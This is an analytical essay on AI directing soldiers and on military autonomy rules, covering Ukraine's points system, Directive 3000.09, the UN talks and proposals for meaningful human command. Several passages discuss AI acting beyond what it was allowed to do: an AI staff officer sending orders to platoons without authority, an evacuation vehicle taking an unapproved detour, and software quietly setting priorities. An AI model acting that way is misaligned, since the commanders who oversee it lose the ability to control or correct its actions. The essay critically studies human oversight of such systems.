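Sparrow and Henschke's best civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm stores goods wherever that will save the most time, so workers need a handheld device to find them. Truck drivers increasingly follow routes from software that also records their speed and may penalise them automatically. These workers obey because their employer requires it and, in the warehouse, because only the software knows where things are. Automation bias explains little of their obedience. Unlike soldiers, warehouse workers also have no enemy hiding things from them. A sergeant who notices turned earth knows something the software doesn't, and soldiers will often be in that position.

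Ukraine's points system steers soldiers more loosely. Units must submit video of their results to earn points, which they spend on equipment. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* reports examples from Andriy Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the state agency behind the system: 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. For ground robot missions logged in Delta, software calculates the points by preset rules once the result has been verified. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems* puts the reward for evacuating one wounded person at 70 to 120 points, about as many as for six to ten enemy casualties.

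People set these rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that officials doubled the reward for killing or badly wounding a soldier after Russia pulled its vehicles back and sent small infantry groups forward. The full list of rates is classified. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, the Defence Ministry announced on 4 December 2026 that short-range air defence units would earn five times as much for a jet-powered drone as for an ordinary Shahed. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in a Business Insider article reposted by Low (2026) that the system leads soldiers to pursue the targets the general staff wants rather than the nearest ones.

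The software keeps the accounts and the ministry directs, so this is a centaur. A unit can also ignore the rates, though it then gets less equipment. The ministry said in August that more than 400 units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in a year, around $2.5 million each. Higher rates also cannot make a robot do what it is unable to do. Evacuation has the highest rate on the published list, but robots still carry out almost none of Ukraine's medical evacuations.

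The system would become a minotaur if software set the point values. A program might raise the value of enemy jammers every hour until units had destroyed enough of them, much as a ride-hailing app raises fares to bring drivers to a busy district. Pilots would then follow priorities that no officer had chosen, and they might not notice, because the points would look the same.

### AI commanders and staff officers

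In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had let an AI program act as supreme commander in computer war games. It stood in for senior officers, who were seldom available, and the researchers limited its memory so that it would forget things like a person. The program commanded only simulated forces in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence that China intends to put soldiers under AI.

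Sparrow and Henschke think that an AI general is less far-fetched than it sounds, because AI learns games by playing them over and over. The obstacle they identify is that a war game must represent weapons, units, terrain and local people accurately before an AI's skill in it will carry over to war. This is harder than simulating mud accurately, which roboticists already struggle to do.

Petraeus expects a more modest change. In a podcast released on 8 October 2026, he predicted AI staff officers within four years, according to Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*. That month he told an audience in India that they would never sleep, eat or take a break. He added, "The human is not in the loop anymore. The human is on the loop," NDTV's *Nobel Laureate In Terms Of Brain Power* reports. His example was an AI agent that watches the air picture and decides to launch an interceptor against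 an incoming drone.

This forecast supports the claim that AI will take over much of the thinking, but not that it will direct soldiers, because Petraeus's agents mostly direct other machines. The AI staff officers could matter more than the interceptors. Human staff officers have no command authority, yet they routinely issue orders in the commander's name. An AI that took over this job could send orders to human platoons without being granted formal authority. A commander could check whether this has happened by counting how many of yesterday's orders a person read before they went out.

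### Whether a machine may send people into danger

Sparrow and Henschke think the moral case for minotaurs is strong. Software that tracks every friendly unit could stop soldiers from shooting each other. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless risk, and software that finds the enemy sooner gives the enemy less time to fire. If the cause is just, there is also a moral reason to field the force most likely to win. Suppose ten soldiers would probably die under a human plan for taking a village, and six under an AI plan. A commander who rejects the AI plan on principle has to justify the four additional deaths that would probably result.

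One might object that a machine won't care about the lives it risks. Sparrow and Henschke separate the fear that AI will waste lives from the feeling that machines should not risk them at all. They expect evidence that minotaurs win battles and reduce the danger to soldiers to ease the first fear. Victories alone would not be enough, since a commander can win while losing more soldiers, so armies would also have to compare casualties.

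The Kantian objection rests on Immanuel Kant's view that we must treat people as ends and never merely as tools, because they can choose freely. A machine seems unable to show anyone that respect. In an interview about the article, Sparrow adds that software can produce reasons for an order but has no "skin in the game" and does not stand behind its words as an officer does.

The objection from domination comes from republican political philosophy, which holds that people are free when deliberation makes the power over them responsive to their interests, and dominated when they can act only as someone stronger permits. On this view, a machine that cannot give and respond to reasons would always exercise arbitrary power.

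Sparrow and Henschke answer both objections by pointing out that human officers also send people to die. Soldiers accept this when they enlist, and military necessity sometimes overrides their interests whoever is in command. The reply is good, but it depends on consent. A volunteer who enlisted under human officers has not obviously agreed to obey software, and a conscript has not agreed to either. The reply also leaves out the limits on an officer's power. A soldier can question an officer, refuse an unlawful order and lodge a complaint, and a court can try the officer. Software could be just as open to challenge if a named officer had to answer for each of its orders. Without that, its power really would be more arbitrary than a human officer's.

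Another intuition is that putting machines in command of people implies that machines matter more. Sparrow and Henschke share this intuition but have trouble turning it into an argument. Software that pulls a fighter out of a dive completely overrides the pilot, but few pilots would find that degrading, because it saves their lives. Perhaps people are offended when a machine raises the risk to the person it commands. An army could act on that distinction by letting software order soldiers to stop when friendly troops are ahead, without human approval, but requiring a named officer to approve any order to advance.

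Sparrow and Henschke argue that if a machine may not send our soldiers into danger, it is hard to see how it may choose which enemy soldiers to kill. Those who reject machine command may therefore have to reject machine targeting too. The argument is, if anything, stronger than they make it, since enemy soldiers, unlike our own, never agreed to serve under our command.

If a soldier dies following a machine's order, the soldier's parents will want to know who was responsible, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold someone further up the chain of command accountable. Nichols wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, but he also thinks the commander must own every risk, because an agent cannot answer for itself. By that reasoning, if an army adopted a British officer's proposal to promote a robot to corporal over human soldiers, the robot's commander would answer for every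 order the robot gave.

The law can also hold the wrong person responsible. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a badly designed system that never gave them the time or information to intervene. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand was close to that position. The sergeant in the ditch is also close to it, and might be blamed for the mine after being pressured to follow the route.

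Sparrow and Henschke describe a conflict between Kantian intuitions and the consequentialist case for minotaurs, and find it far from clear that those who must win wars should resist minotaurs. Both have also pointed to problems outside combat. Henschke told Lushenko that civilians would deeply distrust a foreign force that they believed AI was directing, even if it obeyed every law. Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint explaining, "A computer told me to be here." He also asked who would enlist to be fodder for machines. His one firm limit is that no AI should decide to start a war.

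### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** A human officer gives the mission, and in a minotaur team the software divides it into tasks. For the squad the goal then comes from the software, even though it began with a person. In Ukraine the ministry sets the rates, so the goal remains a human one.

2. **Who chooses the action or target?** The sergeant does, on paper. The choice passes to the assistant once the sergeant cannot check its advice or would suffer for refusing it.

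3. **Who carries it out?** Soldiers do, and they bear the risk. That is the difference between this team and every other in which software chooses.

4. **Who can stop it?** Anyone in the squad can refuse on the spot, which a robot cannot do. The refusal is worth little if the army punishes it. The captain above can overrule the software only as often as time allows.

5. **What happens when communication fails?** A squad that loses its assistant still has nine people who can think, so it should cope much better than a robot that has lost its driver. But that depends on their having kept the skill. Sparrow points to airlines, which train crews to suspect their instruments and to keep flying by hand. At the Army War College, Lushenko had one group of officers plan without AI, another use it to check their work, and a third use it from the start. He concluded that officers need to master planning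 by hand before they can spot a bad answer. An assistant should also give each squad the purpose of its task along with the route, because a squad that knows only the route has nothing to go on when the screen is blank.

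## Rules and proposals for keeping people in command

An army can write rules requiring people to stay in charge of its software. The main American rule on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, regulates weapons, so it does not cover an assistant that directs troops, even one that could send a squad down a mined ditch.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its own targets once activated. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it, as with Patriot in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, but all tanks of a certain model are not.

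An uncrewed Air Force jet that may fire only at one aircraft identified by the pilot directing it is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot lets it fire at any hostile aircraft in an area, it is an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has named only a class of target.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A person therefore need not approve each shot, since an officer can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

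Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such controls might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley is right that the tactical director did not expect a missile to fire when ordering the launchers to be readied.

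Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before forces use them. The officials check for realistic testing, adequate training, a legal review and controls that leave room for human judgment. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved.

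Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had not yet required any programme to go through the review, so it is hard to judge how strict it would be. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments and was then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

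### The 2026 revision

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

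In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new version would prevent it, including when an AI targeting recommendation was the cause. He also feared that an enemy might trick a new weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

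In his July Just Security article, Noah Tan says he thinks the definitions need clarifying rather than replacing. His main example is a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres. A tank the swarm finds there may belong to another unit, or to a friendly one. The commander's limits on time and area help only if they are tight. A better definition would end the authorisation when the group breaks up, unless a sensor has followed each tank throughout.

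Tan also points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of how armies use them. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. The directive forbids commanders to operate such a weapon autonomously without approval. This rule protects better against a deliberate change of policy than against a unit under attack switching the weapon to autonomous mode.

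### Software that directs soldiers

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools, mines or any system that is not a weapon. If a platoon received a robot that picks its own targets and an assistant that tells soldiers where to walk, the directive would require senior officials to review the robot but would not require any review of the assistant.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon in its own right. This would cover a U.S. system similar to Lavender, but probably not an assistant that only picks routes.

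The June memorandum comes a little closer, since the updated directive is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But software that passes orders to a squad could be part of that chain. The memorandum also makes commanders personally accountable for some uses of AI, though these concern censorship, ideological bias and surveillance.

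Suppliers are unlikely to fill the gap. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither safeguard concerned software that directs soldiers.

American military law gives some protection to a sergeant who ignores a software recommendation. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes disobedience of a lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces", and software is not a member, so the sergeant probably commits no offence. But a company commander could remove that protection by ordering every squad to follow the software's recommendations.

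The law of command responsibility gives commanders a good reason to read orders issued by software before soldiers receive them. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule still applies when a commander lets software issue the orders.

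A commander's legal responsibility for subordinates' crimes is a reason for care rather than a ban. It applies only to crimes, and losing soldiers in a mined ditch on a program's advice is not a war crime. The law also assumes that subordinates committed the crime, which is one reason it fits machines badly. According to Just Security's article, it is unclear whether a court could hold the commander responsible if the swarm hunting scattered tanks broke the law.

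None of these rules would stop software from directing friendly soldiers. The Pentagon could partly fix this by applying the directive's standard for weapon controls to software assistants. A headset would then have to show which instructions came from an officer and which from the software.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many of those who wanted limits called for "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues cite four elements that definitions of this phrase tend to share: operators have training and clear information, they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it, the weapon is predictable and well tested, and a system of accountability covers it from design to retirement.

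These elements help identify cases where people have control only on paper. The crew that shot down the Tornado and officers who spent 20 seconds on each target had the final say, but the crew lacked information and the officers lacked time, so neither had meaningful control.

The UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording allows looser supervision of a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles than of a drone over a town. It also makes it easier for a government to claim that its situation calls for very little control.

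Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that governments agreed on the basic elements of a definition in September 2026. On the last day of that meeting, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours getting provisions removed from the draft, according to the Ukrainian site Glavcom, which summarises a Washington Post report. Each had about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and smaller delegations could not keep up. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* lists the main provisions removed: a requirement that a person verify a target selected by AI before a strike, a requirement that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethics.

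Washington's objection to the verification rule is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which has never required a person to check every target. Its objection to the words "predictably" and "reliably" is harder to explain, since the directive already requires weapons to function as anticipated under realistic conditions. Perhaps the United States accepts the standard but does not want other governments to judge its compliance.

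A check before each strike would prevent some mistakes but not all unlawful attacks. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then chose the target, apparently propane tanks. Checking the target would not have prevented the attack if the operators meant to hit the station.

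Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for a treaty because existing law is designed for human decisions. He cites a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years ago, after people had selected only an area. The September text is advisory. A review conference was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, but its decision does not appear to have been widely reported by early December.

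### A separate command for machines

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports the timetable in a memo of 30 November:

| Deadline | Step |
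|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Tell the services to set up careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new command of this type needs legislation. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

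The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems with industry and the rest of the military. This mission doesn't specify who would direct a robot in battle. The command might work like U.S. Special Operations Command, which trains and equips its own troops but usually lends them to a regional commander for an operation. Or it might keep control of its machines and fly or drive missions on request.

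Suppose the command lends an infantry company four armed robots with their crews. The captain wants all four to enter a village first, but the crews' own headquarters has told them to hold two back because replacements take a month. Following the captain's order risks robots to protect soldiers, while following the headquarters' order may mean soldiers have to go in early to protect robots, the reverse of what General Rainey wanted. The Pentagon should decide whose order prevails before the first crew deploys.

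A separate command could also produce better operators. Patriot crews moved to other jobs before they became proficient, but a soldier with a career in robotics might work with the same kind of machine for ten years. However, infantry officers might then leave robots to the specialists and never learn what the machines can do. The Army has created its own command for autonomy, FASCOM, so its robot units may get instructions from two headquarters.

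### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to change the standard to meaningful human command, under which a person sets the purpose and limits of a task and the machine decides how to carry it out. They support the idea with the fictional evacuation vehicle that took a detour its commander had not yet approved, and with a comparison with R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether machines can meet the principles of mission command.

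| Can a machine do this? | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust its commander in return | No | No |
| Share the commander's understanding of the task | Partly | Yes, well enough to work with |
| Act on the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Follow orders that leave the method open | Partly | Yes |
| Use initiative | Partly | Yes, inside set limits |
| Accept risk | Yes | Yes |

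The case for the four upgrades rests on advances in AI and on the vehicle's behaviour in the story. AI has improved since 2020, but the story's writers decided how well the vehicle performs. A trial with real vehicles, unexpected obstacles and jammed radios would be much better evidence.

They also exaggerate the difference between command and control. They object that meaningful control requires constant supervision, but by their own definition it need not mean remote control. An officer can control a weapon quite tightly by fixing its area, time and targets before launch. The real difference is in what a machine does when it meets something outside its limits. Under control it stops or asks, while under command it may go on if it judges that the purpose requires it.

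In the story, much depends on that judgment. Suppose the planned journey took an hour. The commander wanted to hear about any detour that would add more than three minutes. Dust added between one and two minutes and the detour about four, so the vehicle arrived five or six minutes late. That delay is harmless if the patient is stable, but the order did not specify how much delay was acceptable.

Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, offered a more cautious version, modeled on the directives that patients write in case they become unable to speak for themselves. An officer would specify in advance what a machine may do in given situations. The evacuation order could have said: "If I do not answer within a minute, accept a detour of up to ten minutes. For anything longer, return to the last place where you had a signal." This works for situations the officer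 foresees. The version in the story also covers surprises, but the commander has to trust the machine to understand the purpose.

Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to rest on the whole unit's system of controls instead of one operator's power to override the machine. This suits complex systems, where one operator rarely causes a failure alone. But a court can't try a system of controls, so a person still has to authorize the order and answer for it. They also want each robot to have something like a rank that shows which tasks it is fit for. An army that adopted this would need to make clear that a robot's rank gives it no authority over soldiers.

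They acknowledge that soldiers may misread a machine that acts independently. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, and the platoon could easily take this for affection and start treating the vehicle as its dog.

### The handler model

Nathan Wood thinks comparing AI to dogs can be useful if soldiers treat the comparison carefully. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he proposes that people who work with unpredictable AI should act as handlers rather than users. A dog handler cannot explain exactly why the dog behaves as it does, but has trained with it long enough to sense when it may misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than technical explanations.

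Under this model, handlers would work with an AI system while engineers were still training it, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a strike, but the handler would have to halt it if the system was likely to harm civilians. Afterwards, the handler would help diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. The Army's Patriot operators had almost none of this. Hawley's demonstration course suggests that practice with difficult cases works.

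Even a handler who is familiar with a system may not know about its rare mistakes. If a system makes a serious mistake on average once in 500 tasks, a handler who has watched it complete 500 has about a 37% chance of never having seen that mistake. Deliberate attempts to break the system help because they concentrate on difficult cases. Handlers would need to repeat them after each major software update, since a system's behaviour, unlike a dog's, can change overnight.

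Wood also points out that a dog's mistake affects one dog, while a fault in networked software can spread to every machine that runs it. Handlers have to watch for different signs of failure too, because a dog may fail out of fear and software may fail because of jamming or corrupted training data. Attachment to machines is another problem, as when a bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the vehicle as replaceable, so that the handler can lose the vehicle without losing the partner.

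One proposal would make the handler responsible for what the AI does. This is clearer than dividing the blame among many people, but it could make the handler a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a bad design. A handler can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a warning sign, but a fault introduced by a recent update is the responsibility of whoever approved the update.

### The first four questions

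| Rule or proposal | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the action or target? | Who carries it out? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders | An operator, or the weapon within approved limits | The weapon | An operator, if the design allows it |
| UN draft, September 2026 | Each government's commanders | The weapon may, without a required human check | The weapon | Depends on each government's reading of "context" |
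| Autonomous Warfare Command | Probably the regional commander | Undecided | Specialist crews and their machines | Whichever headquarters controls the crews |
| Meaningful human command | A human commander | The machine, within the commander's intent | The machine | The commander, while the link works |
| Handler model | An officer | The AI, once the handler releases it | The AI | The handler, mainly before release |

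None of them covers a machine that gives orders to soldiers.

### When time is short

Directive 3000.09 is weakest in fast defensive fights, because it exempts many of the weapons used in them from senior review. It relies on a supervisor being able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A gun that fires before its supervisor can decide would not meet that standard. The Pentagon could test whether supervisors can act in time by timing ordinary crews, including tired ones. The UN draft has a similar weakness, since a government could treat any shortage of time as a context that calls for less control.

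A separate command for machines would add delay whenever a captain had to ask another headquarters for permission. Meaningful human command saves time during a mission but takes time beforehand. The commander in the story had to choose a route and dictate limits during a battle. If each order took three minutes and had to be renewed every 20 minutes, one commander could direct only six machines and would have almost no time for anything else.

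Handlers should be the fastest to notice trouble, because an experienced person can recognise it without working out its cause. But they might manage this with only a few machines at once. Someone responsible for 25 robots cannot watch them all closely, even if every robot runs the same familiar software.

### When communication fails

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon may continue without a communications link as long as it stays within the time and area its commander intended. That limit is sensible, but the weapon needs to determine its position to stay within the area, and an enemy who jams its radio will probably jam satellite navigation too. A short time limit is safer than an area limit because a clock is harder to jam.

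The verification rule dropped from the UN draft would have barred a weapon from attacking any new target after it lost contact. That would protect civilians, but jamming would stop attacks, as it would under the Air Force's rule for its uncrewed jets. The Autonomous Warfare Command would need a simple rule that the officer on the spot takes over the machines when their crews cannot reach their own headquarters.

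Meaningful human command copes best with broken links, because Hepworth and colleagues designed it for them. It fails when the commander has not said what silence means, as in the story, and Devitt's advance instructions would fix much of that problem. The handler model has more trouble because an AI's handler depends on data sent over the same link as the orders, whereas a dog's handler can read its posture from a few metres away. Once the link fails, the AI's handler can neither see a warning sign nor call the system back. Handlers should therefore release a system for no longer than they have seen it work safely alone.
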